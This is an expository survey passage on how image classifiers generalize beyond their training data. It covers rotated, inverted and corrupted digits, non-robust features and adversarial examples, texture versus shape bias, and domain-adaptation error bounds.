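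Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides all of a network's scores by a single constant, chosen on held-out digits so that confidence matches accuracy. It worked well on ordinary test digits. On rotated digits, almost every method except the uncorrected softmax gave better probabilities than temperature scaling. This makes sense, because a constant chosen on upright digits contains no information about how accuracy changes with angle.

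Stochastic variational inference did best on rotated digits. It learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. To classify a digit, Ovadia and colleagues drew 300 sets of weights from these ranges and averaged the predictions. The method had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, but on rotated ones it was confidently wrong much less often. They found it hard to get working on larger datasets, and warned that the ranking of methods on MNIST didn't hold elsewhere. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports a related method whose uncertainty rises more steeply as the digits rotate, and whose predictions worsen less.

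Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, reanalysed the same predictions using a measure that is easier to interpret. For each image, they took the smallest set of digits whose confidences add up to at least 95%, and counted how often the set contained the right one. At 15°, the sets from all seven methods still contained the right digit at least 95% of the time. Most methods' sets had hardly grown, but those from variational inference already averaged more than two digits. At larger angles, every method's sets missed the right digit increasingly often, until the trend reversed at about 120°. Kompa and colleagues think the reversal occurs because some digits, such as 0 and 8, look the same upside down.

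Other digits turn into each other. A 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9, but the rotated test still labels it "6", so a network that reads it as a person would is marked wrong. Scores at large angles are therefore partly an artefact of the labels. A digit reader also shouldn't be fully invariant to rotation, because it would have to give a 6 and its upside-down copy the same label, and could tell sixes from nines only by small differences in how people write them. A tolerance of about 30° either way is closer to what the task needs.

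### Light on dark, dark on light

Inverting a digit's brightness doesn't change its shape or position. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect on a version of LeNet-5 that correctly classified 99.2% of MNIST's test digits. The network correctly classified 34.7% of their negatives, and it predicted "4" and "6" far too often.

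The edge detector shows how this can happen. Inversion replaces each brightness x with 1 − x, so a detector's sum Σwx becomes Σw − Σwx. The edge detector's weights add up to zero, so its response changes from 3 to −3. Many networks replace negative sums with zero, and in those the detector no longer responds to the edge. Detectors whose weights don't add up to zero now respond all over the bright, empty background.

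Hosseini and colleagues then added shifted and mirrored digits to the training data. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 99.3%, but accuracy on negatives fell to 12.4%, barely better than guessing, and repeated runs gave similar results. They concluded that the extra images had made the network more specialized to the kind of image it was trained on. All the added digits were still light on dark, so they did not train the network to ignore whether a digit was lighter or darker than its background.

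People recognise negatives far better than networks do, at least with traffic signs. Ten volunteers matched signs to a chart of the 43 types without knowing that some of the images were negatives. Inversion lowered their accuracy on colour images from 98.5% to 97.3%, while a network trained on ordinary signs fell from 98.5% to 12.7%. The volunteers could search the chart for the sign with the nearest shape. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, report that such networks are also worse than people at recognising faces with reversed contrast.

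Hosseini and colleagues first suggested that standard training fails to teach networks the structure of objects. Their follow-up, *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, qualified this. Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images differed widely on negatives, and some did well. Performance depended on the starting weights, the added training images and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's responses during training.

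Adding negatives to the training set also helps with other kinds of digit. Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization*, used the earlier test of transfer from MNIST to four other collections. As a baseline for their own method, they trained a network in the ordinary way on the MNIST digits and their negatives:

| Training digits | USPS | MNIST-M | SYN | SVHN | Mean |
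|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST only | 76.9% | 52.7% | 39.6% | 27.8% | 49.3% |
| MNIST and its negatives | 90.9% | 73.9% | 58.6% | 54.2% | 69.4% |

This one alteration did slightly better than the random mixture of distortions in the earlier comparison, which reached 66.4%. The gain on SVHN makes sense because house numbers can be dark on light. The 14-point gain on USPS is more surprising because USPS, like MNIST, is plain handwriting. Tian and colleagues suggest that the negatives strengthen what the network learns about the structure of digits, which fits the result, but they didn't test this separately. *Examining and Mitigating Kernel Saturation in Convolutional Neural Networks using Negative Images* (2021) found that adding negatives to MNIST training doesn't necessarily lead to perfect accuracy.

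### Fifteen ways to spoil a digit

To test more than rotation and inversion, Mu and Gilmer started with 31 alterations. They set each at a strength that made networks less accurate but left the digits readable, then chose 15 that caused different kinds of failure. Some imitate camera or scanner faults, and others imitate weather or marks on the page. "Stripe" inverts a vertical band in the middle of the image, and "Canny edges" keeps only the outlines of the strokes.

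The table gives the accuracy of three networks. The plain one trained only on clean digits. The second trained on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to mislead the network. The third is the plain network after further training on the 30 alterations other than the one in that row.

| Alteration | Plain | Adversarial training | Trained on the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
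| Shifted | 56.3% | 53.8% | 87.4% |
| Canny edges | 67.2% | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| Stripe | 91.5% | 62.5% | 75.4% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| Zigzag line | 91.8% | 70.1% | 96.1% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Rotated | 93.7% | 91.5% | 94.3% |
| Glass blur | 94.0% | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% | 95.8% |
| Rescaled | 96.0% | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Brightened | 97.3% | 44.6% | 95.0% |
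| Sheared | 97.7% | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| Spatter | 97.8% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Dotted line | 98.1% | 93.2% | 98.8% |
| Shot noise | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Mean of the 15 | 90.7% | 78.8% | 92.2% |

(Mu and Gilmer's own averages are slightly higher, because they include the clean digits.)

The plain network misread 9.3% of the altered digits, about twelve times its error rate on clean ones. Two alterations, shifted digits and Canny edges, caused more than half of those errors. The network did quite well on most of the others, so the average is a poor estimate of its error rate on any particular one. Mu and Gilmer checked by eye that the digits remained readable, but they didn't measure how accurately people read them.

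Five networks designed to resist adversarial examples all had lower average accuracy than the plain network. The three that used adversarial training made more than twice as many errors as the plain one. Earlier research had found a likely reason. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, so a network can cancel tiny changes by rounding each pixel to whichever is nearer. Raising the brightness can push the background over the halfway point, and then rounding erases the digit. On brightened digits, these three networks had accuracies between 10% and 45%.

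Adversarial training is harmful in some cases and helpful in others. It helped with outlines here, and Mu and Gilmer note that it greatly improves results on distorted colour photographs. On MNIST, the defence relied on a peculiarity of the dataset that the new test images lacked.

Damaged strokes also reduce accuracy. In *Morpho-MNIST*, Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018) made strokes swell at one point or broke them in three places. Accuracy on the altered digits was 5.4 percentage points lower for a LeNet-5 network, but only 1.5 points lower for a simple program that compares each image with stored examples. The program may have lost less accuracy because the damage affects few pixels and barely changes an image's distance from its nearest stored examples.

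### Two remedies and what they assume

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images with their labels unchanged, is the simpler remedy. LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 shifted, rescaled, squeezed or sheared digits to MNIST's 60,000, which reduced LeNet-5's error rate on ordinary test digits from 0.95% to 0.8%. The designer has to know which changes to expect, and those changes have to leave the label correct. A 6 turned by 20° is still a 6, but turning it by 180° makes it look like a 9.

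The first assumption is the bigger obstacle. When Mu and Gilmer trained the network on an alteration, it correctly classified about 99% of the digits with that alteration. Training on only the other 30 alterations helped much less, as the last column of the table shows. It greatly improved accuracy on shifted digits but reduced it on stripes and on rescaled digits. Averaged over all 31 alterations, accuracy on the one left out rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

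The other remedy is to build the symmetry into the network, as Taco Cohen and Max Welling did in 2016. Their networks share weights across orientations as well as positions. In the simplest version, the network applies four copies of each detector, turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, all with the same weights. For the edge detector above, the upright copy responds with 3 to an upright edge, and the copy turned by 90° responds with 3 to an edge turned by 90°. A quarter turn of the image therefore turns the feature maps and moves each response to the next copy. If the later layers follow the same rule, the whole network is equivariant to quarter turns without training on any turned digits.

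This guarantee is exact, but it covers only the symmetry the designer chose. An edge at 45° still gets a response of only 2 from each of the two nearest copies, so intermediate angles need more copies or more elaborate filters. Equivariance to rotation also doesn't help with inverted or striped digits. If the network's last step keeps only the strongest response across all orientations, the network can no longer distinguish a 6 from a 9, so a digit classifier has to keep some record of which way up the shape was.

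### Learning rotation from other objects

Both remedies apply the change to every class. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) investigates whether this is necessary, or whether what a network learns from rotated views of some objects carries over to others.

The experiments used computer models of 50 airplanes, 50 cars and 50 abstract shapes made of blocks. In a typical experiment, the network had to identify which of the 50 airplanes an image showed. For between 10 and 40 of the airplanes, the training images covered all orientations in three dimensions. For the rest, they covered only a narrow range, such as views with the nose pointing down. The test showed this second group in orientations missing from their training images. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Every training set had 200,000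 images, regardless of how many airplanes were fully covered.

Accuracy on the new orientations rose with the number of fully covered airplanes, but almost all of the improvement was on views that looked like a familiar one turned in the plane of the image, as when someone turns a photograph on a table. The networks also recognised airplanes in views only slightly different from familiar ones, and in some views with a similar outline, such as an airplane from behind after training on the front. In the remaining orientations, accuracy stayed at or below chance. A simple formula based on these three kinds of similarity predicted which orientations the networks would recognise, with a correlation above 0.8 in every condition.

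The pattern was the same in four types of network, including a transformer, the design behind most current large models. It also appeared when the fully covered objects were airplanes and the others were block shapes. Cooper and colleagues propose that some units learn to respond to a part, such as a wing, at any angle, and then respond the same way to similar parts of other objects. Units did respond more consistently across the orientations where recognition worked. This is a correlation, though, and the researchers didn't alter the units to test whether accuracy depends on them.

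Turning a digit on a page rotates it in the plane of the image, the kind of rotation that carried over best in Cooper and colleagues' study. A network trained on some digits at every angle might therefore learn to read the others when turned, although the study didn't include digits. The success was also modest in places, because the researchers counted an orientation as workable even if accuracy there was only just above guessing. When they instead randomly rotated every object's training images, accuracy on those views became high, so augmenting every class was still more effective.

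The study used fairly small networks and clean images of single objects under fixed lighting. Cooper and colleagues leave newer models to later work, but they cite several studies, the latest from 2025, in which networks did poorly on objects in unfamiliar orientations even after training on millions of images. They also note that people and other primates can recognise objects from new viewpoints that rotating a flat picture could not produce. They suspect that these views are hard for networks because parts of the object hide one another.

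## What regularities do image classifiers rely on, and can people see them?

A convolutional network can label thousands of new photographs correctly and then mislabel one of them after a change too small for people to notice. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked how the same network could do both. Its sensitivity to changes that people can't see suggests that it hasn't learned what people mean by "cat", but then its success on new cats needs another explanation.

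They suggested that the test and training photographs share backgrounds, colours and typical amounts of fine detail, as well as kinds of object, because both sets come from one source. These surface statistics can predict the label without being part of the object. For example, a large area of blue predicts an airplane. A network that relied on them would do well on a held-out test, so its score would not reveal that it had relied on them.

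### Removing the fine detail

To check this, Jo and Bengio needed images that people would still recognise but whose surface statistics had changed. They preferred filtered images to negatives, because people also find negatives harder to recognise.

The filters use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Wide waves (low frequencies) form the broad areas of light and dark, and narrow waves (high frequencies) form the fine detail. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 of these components in each colour channel. The filters set some components to zero and add up the rest to produce a filtered image. In natural photographs, a component's power falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so people can recognise most pictures without the high frequencies.

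The *radial filter* keeps only the frequencies within a fixed distance of zero, which blurs the image. The *random filter* deletes each frequency component with 10% probability. Jo and Bengio randomly chose which components to delete once and used the same choice for every image, which left faint patterns and sometimes strange colours.

They filtered the SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They left out MNIST because its digits became hard to recognise after filtering. The radial filter kept 61 of the 1,024 components for SVHN and 377 for CIFAR-10. They then trained each network on one version of a dataset and tested it on all three versions. The table shows the error rates of a 200-layer network on CIFAR-10.

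| Trained on | Original images | Radial filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Radial filter | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random filter | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on randomly filtered images did worst, with an error rate 28 percentage points higher on blurred images than on images like those it had trained on. A 92-layer network, more than twice as deep, had the same gap. On SVHN, the largest gap was about 8 points.

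In the second row, a network trained only on blurred photographs misclassified 6.4% of the original ones, barely more than the network trained on the originals. The broad shapes that survive blurring therefore contain nearly all the information needed for this task. The network trained on the originals could have relied on those shapes too, but it came to depend on fine detail, and its error rate rose by 18 points when blurring removed that detail.

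Jo and Bengio concluded that current networks were not learning high-level abstractions, which goes further than their results support. The network trained on the originals still classified 77% of the blurred images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it had learned a good deal besides fine detail. They judged by eye that the filtered images were easy to recognise, but didn't measure how well people did on them.

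Training on all three versions reduced the gap to about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on SVHN. Jo and Bengio thought the network had probably gained only a "superficial robustness" to these filters, and that some other alteration might cause a new gap. Mu and Gilmer's later experiment with digits supports this concern, since training on 30 alterations hardly improved average accuracy on a 31st.

### Useful patterns that people can't see

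In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the invisible changes behind adversarial examples alter real features of the images, ones that help to classify ordinary photographs but that people don't notice. Many researchers had previously attributed adversarial examples to flaws in the networks.

For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they treat a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

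average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robust* if this still holds after the most harmful change δ within a fixed size limit:

average of min_δ [ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is a non-robust feature.

A feature can be highly predictive and still easy to reverse, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an image has 3,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each value averages 0.51 across images in class A and 0.49 across images in class B. This difference is far too small to see, but the mean of all 3,000 values in an image has a standard deviation of 0.2/√3,000, or about 0.004. Checking whether this mean exceeds 0.5 therefore gives the right class about 99.7% of the time. Darkening every pixel of the class A images by 0.02, about five steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255,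 makes the same check wrong for about 99.7% of them. Pixels in real photographs aren't independent, but a network can add up many weak signals in the same way.

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In the random scheme, every class is equally likely. In the deterministic scheme, the target depends on the true class, so that every cat might get the target "deer", for example.
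3. Change the image's pixels, within a strict size limit, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the changed image with the target class. To a person, it still looks like a cat, and the label "deer" looks like a mistake.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels only, then test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

On CIFAR-10, the size limit amounts to about two steps out of 255 per brightness value if the change is spread evenly. The second dataset, Restricted ImageNet, groups photographs from the large ImageNet collection into a few broad classes. The new networks had these accuracies on ordinary test images:

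| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The deterministic result is lower but more striking, because the visible content of the images is now misleading about their labels, not just unrelated to them as it is with random targets. Every visible cat is labelled "deer", so a network that learned from the visible content would call the cats in the test set deer and get almost nothing right. The new network nevertheless labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

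The second network learned to classify ordinary photographs, which shows that the invisible changes contained patterns useful for that task. If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing that helped it with normal images. However, the experiment doesn't show how much a normally trained network relies on these patterns, because the altered training sets contained little other useful information. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that it also doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way.

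### Objections to the relabelling experiment

Alternatively, the invisible changes may also have slightly strengthened ordinary, robust features. With random targets, even a faint trace of "deer" in the images labelled "deer" would help a classifier, because the visible content does not, on average, favour a different label. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with ten simple features that provably withstand small changes. A classifier trained on only these features of the random-target images labelled 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Robust features can therefore explain part of the 63.3%, perhaps a larger part than this simple classifier could detect. With deterministic targets, the same test gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so robust features are less likely to explain the deterministic result.

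Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and it still learned to classify the original test set. Wallace saw the relabelling experiment, which used altered images, as a special case of learning from another network's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that such errors contain real information. A network may label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, and a second network can learn that association from the wrong label. The association helps it classify the test images only because frogs often appear against green backgrounds there too.

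Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed invisible changes that contain no such information. The usual method changes the image x so that one network f assigns it to the target class t. Nakkiran added a condition, that ten other networks f_i should still give the true class y, and minimised

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

where L is a network's error for the stated class. The first term makes the change work on f, and the second prevents it from working on the others. Nakkiran then repeated the deterministic experiment on CIFAR-10, with each class relabelled as the next:

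| | Usual method | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Change misleads the original network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Change misleads a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy after retraining, true labels | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy after retraining, shifted labels | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned the visible content and attached the shifted labels to it, just as a person would. These changes did exploit quirks of one network. (Nakkiran allowed changes five times as large as in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, which may be why the 33.2% differs from 43.7%.)

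Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with some noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can do this even when the images are changed by very large amounts. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of its training examples, including the mislabeled ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a shift of 0.01 in brightness.

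Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's changes neither misled other networks nor taught them anything, which fits their theory that a change misleads several networks when it alters features they all use. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both explanations, separating adversarial samples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that don't.

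In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether patterns of this kind should be called features of the images, arguing that a real feature should help with more than one kind of training. They made CIFAR-10 images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and used them for ordinary training with labels and for three methods that don't need labels. These methods train a network to fill in hidden parts of an image, match altered copies of the same image, or remove noise. To measure what a network had learned, they fitted a simple classifier to its internal responses and divided the accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on natural images.

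On the worst of the four methods, this ratio was 0.79 for robust features but only 0.31 for non-robust ones. The non-robust features worked well in training with labels but poorly with the other three methods, so Li and colleagues called them "paradigm-wise shortcuts". They had extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which might favour that method, so they repeated the test with features taken from the other three. Each set also worked best with the method it came from.

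This limits how widely the patterns are useful, but it doesn't overturn the relabelling result. Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature as one that predicts the label, and the patterns meet that definition. Li and colleagues set a stricter standard, closer to what people mean by recognising something. Ilyas and colleagues also reported that ordinary training on images with only robust features produces a network that resists adversarial changes. Li and colleagues' work weakens that claim. Under a stronger attack, such networks kept only about 12% to 19% accuracy, depending on the type of change.

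### Invisible patterns in ordinary photographs

The relabelling experiment forces a network to learn from invisible patterns. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of these patterns on unaltered photographs by comparing a standard network with an adversarially trained one, which should rely less on non-robust features. Both networks were right on 66% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and both were wrong on 20%. The standard network alone was right on 10%, and the adversarially trained network alone on 4%.

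Zhang and colleagues then removed high frequencies, which carry fine detail, from the photographs and tested the standard network again. Its accuracy on the photographs that only it had classified correctly fell from 100% to 23.7% under a strong filter. On those that only the other network had classified correctly, a milder filter raised the standard network's accuracy from 0% to 31.8%. The researchers concluded that fine detail helps the standard network classify the first group correctly but causes it to misclassify the second.

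Some of this change comes from how they chose the groups. The network started with 100% accuracy on the first group and 0% on the second, so any disturbance that flips close decisions would lower the first figure and raise the second, as observed. Consistent with this explanation, they found that trimming 2% from the edge of the images removed about a third of the photographs from the misled group, but nearly as many others entered it. The size of the drop in the first group is harder to explain this way, because accuracy under the milder filter was still 85.1% on photographs that both networks had classified correctly.

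Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the misleading detail alone could cause the error. They combined the high frequencies of a misclassified photograph with the low frequencies of a correctly classified one. The wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail's effect depends on the rest of the image.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding from everyday photographs to medical images, where the features again look like noise to people when isolated.

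### Classifying from a few pixels

People can also fail to recognise what a network uses when the pixels it receives are unaltered. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest part of an image that a network needs to classify it. Starting with a full CIFAR-10 image, they repeatedly blanked out the pixel that mattered least to the network's confidence in its answer, until only 5% of the pixels were left. These roughly 51 pixels, out of 1,024, were often scattered across the image.

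One network classified 95.2% of the full test images correctly and 94.8% of these fragments. It was slightly more confident about the fragments. Four people classified a sample of the fragments and got 19.2% right, compared with about 94% for people looking at full images. The choice of pixels was essential, because the network did no better than guessing on fragments made of random pixels.

The procedure searches a vast number of possible fragments for one that preserves this network's answer, so its success shows only that such a fragment nearly always exists. The network may still use the other 95% of the image when it classifies the whole. A second network of the same design, trained separately, classified just 25.8% of the same fragments correctly.

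Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the fragments alone. These networks classified 95.0% of the test fragments correctly, and the researchers took this as proof that the fragments contain real statistical patterns. But the first network had access to the whole image when the pixels were chosen, so the positions of the remaining pixels may reveal its answer. If the procedure tended to keep pixels near the top for ships and near the bottom for trucks, a new network could use the positions and ignore the colours. Networks trained on randomly chosen pixels, which avoid this problem, reached 51%, five times the rate of guessing, so even a random twentieth of the pixels is quite informative.

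On ImageNet, the pixels that were enough for a classifier to answer confidently often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they included the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. People can see these cues and understand why they help, since traffic lights often appear against the sky. A photograph of a traffic light in front of a building would lack that cue.

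Classifiers seem to cope better with changed conditions when they rely on more of the image. Carter and colleagues blanked out a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing, which made it harder for a network to depend on any small set of them. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by one point, to 94.2%, but accuracy on noisy, blurred and otherwise damaged versions rose from 75.1% to 80.4%.

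### Texture or shape?

People can easily see texture, but they seldom identify an object by texture alone. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks do. They used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image and gives it the surface patterns of another. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, they made 1,280 images whose shape and texture came from different things, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

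People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 classes. Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the image's shape or its texture, and calculated the share that matched the shape. That share was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network. Three other networks scored between 17% and 43%.

One likely reason is that ImageNet doesn't require a network to use an object's overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can only combine evidence from separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the outline of most objects. The right class was still among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs.

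Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet training photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. When shape and texture suggested different objects, a ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time, so the network's design did not force it to prefer texture. It was also more accurate than a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs under most kinds of image distortion, but not blurring.

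Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected to the test. The transferred textures also contained colours and pieces of shape, such as parts of outlines. They covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

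Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an animal's head. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

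| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when images had less texture, but only 28% when their local shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues concluded that it relies mainly on local shape, and that its apparent bias toward texture may have come from fragments of shape in the transferred textures. Better training greatly reduced the reliance on local shape, and CLIP, which was trained on captions, came closest to people.

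The cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when two cues disagree, while the removal test measures how much accuracy falls when a cue is removed. A network could classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still be accurate without texture if the shape is intact.

The removal test also removes more of the shape than of the texture. Burgert and colleagues measured that their smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. This could explain part of the difference between 80% and 28%. Comparing the network with people under the same filter avoids the problem. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so the network depended on texture more than people did, even if it depended on local shape still more.

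Part of the disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture full of bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of a single bottle as local shape. Both sets of results suggest that the older networks relied heavily on small parts of the image and less on how the parts fit together.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further problems with the cue-conflict images. People often couldn't recognise the textures, and agreed with one another much less about them than about the shapes. When networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 16, they named the right shape for 4% of the images and the right texture for 21%. The test's scores therefore come from images that networks mostly fail to recognise.

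Kim and colleagues also criticised scoring shape preference as a ratio. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. A network's shape score can therefore rise because it has become worse at textures, even if it has become no better at shapes. There is separate evidence that the ResNet-50 trained on painted styles did improve. Its five best guesses included the right class for 79.0% of restyled test images, compared with 16.4% for the network trained on ordinary photographs.

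Their own test presents shape and texture separately, using classes that people can easily recognise by shape, such as an hourglass, or by texture, such as a strawberry. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average. These figures don't show which cue would determine a network's answer when the two conflict. Some of the gap may also arise because the shape and texture classes are different and one set is harder to identify.

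The features a network relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks separately on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. Local shape mattered most for everyday photographs. The networks trained on medical images depended more on colour than the others did, and those trained on aerial or satellite images depended more on texture. Seen from above, a field or residential area has no characteristic outline, and a person would recognise it in large part by its texture.

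## Why does learning from one kind of input carry over to another?

A classifier trained on one set of images should work on another if the images are similar enough and the same rule labels both. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) makes this idea precise by proving a limit on how much worse a classifier can do on the second set than on the first.

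### An upper limit on the error

Let H be the set of classifiers that a training method could produce, such as one network with every possible setting of its weights. For every classifier h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target. The other two quantities depend on the datasets and H, but not on h.

The *divergence* d(S, T) measures how differently the classifiers in H behave on the two sets of images. Pick two classifiers from H and measure how often they disagree with each other on source images, and how often on target images. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these rates that any pair produces:

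d(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

This definition doesn't involve labels, so researchers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled images. A difference between the datasets doesn't add to the divergence if no classifier in H responds to it.

The last term, λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), is the combined source and target error of h*, the classifier in H for which that sum is lowest. λ is large when the two datasets need different rules, as with MNIST and the Kannada digits, where the shape that means 2 in one can mean 3 or 7 in the other.

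The proof has three steps:

1. If h gets a target image wrong, then either h* also gets it wrong or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).
2. By the definition of the divergence, P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d(S, T).
3. If h and h* disagree on a source image, at least one of them is wrong. So P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound. Ben-David and colleagues state it for two classes, but each step also works for ten.

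For neural networks, the bound can be too loose to be useful. A flexible network may have two settings of its weights that agree on every source image and disagree on every target image. The divergence is then 2, its largest possible value, and the bound on the target error is at least 100%. The theorem is still useful as a guide to what to reduce. Ganin and Lempitsky's method for reading house numbers tried to reduce the divergence by learning features that a second classifier couldn't use to tell the datasets apart. But nobody can check λ with unlabelled images, because it depends on the target's labels.

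### The bound and the census digits

The error rates from the 1992 census trial can be put into the bound. When Grother trained on the workers' digits, the error rate rose by 5.1 percentage points, from 1.7% on the workers' digits to 6.8% on the students'. With training on the students' digits, it fell by 0.3 points, from 3.8% on the students' digits to 3.5% on the workers'.

Swapping source and target changes neither the divergence nor λ. If we treat the measured error rates as exact, ½ d(S, T) + λ must be at least 5.1 points, or the bound would fail for the classifier trained on the workers' digits. In the other direction, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore at least 3.8 + 5.1 = 8.9%, and the actual rate was 3.5%. The theorem is consistent with both results but can't explain why they were so different.

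Differences in the diversity of training data can explain why learning carries over better in one direction than the other. Suppose two collections of digits are identical except that 5% of the digits in one are crossed sevens, where the other has plain sevens. The divergence between the collections is the same in both directions. But a classifier trained without crossed sevens may misread all of them, which would add five percentage points to its error rate on the more varied collection, while a classifier trained on the more varied collection has trained on every shape in the other.

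Wilkinson and colleagues report that the students' digits were more varied, with a total pixel variance of 636.8, compared with 575.5 for the workers' digits. Capturing three quarters of the variance took 70 numbers per digit for the students and only 43 for the workers. The greater variety contributes to the asymmetry in two ways, because it made the students' digits both harder to classify and better to train on.

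Pixel variance is only a rough guide to how well learning carries over, though. The workers' letters varied more than the students', for both capitals and small letters. Training on the workers' letters led to a smaller rise in error than training on the students' for small letters (3.9 points compared with 6.7), but a larger rise for capitals (5.2 points compared with 2.8).

### Preprocessing and built-in invariance

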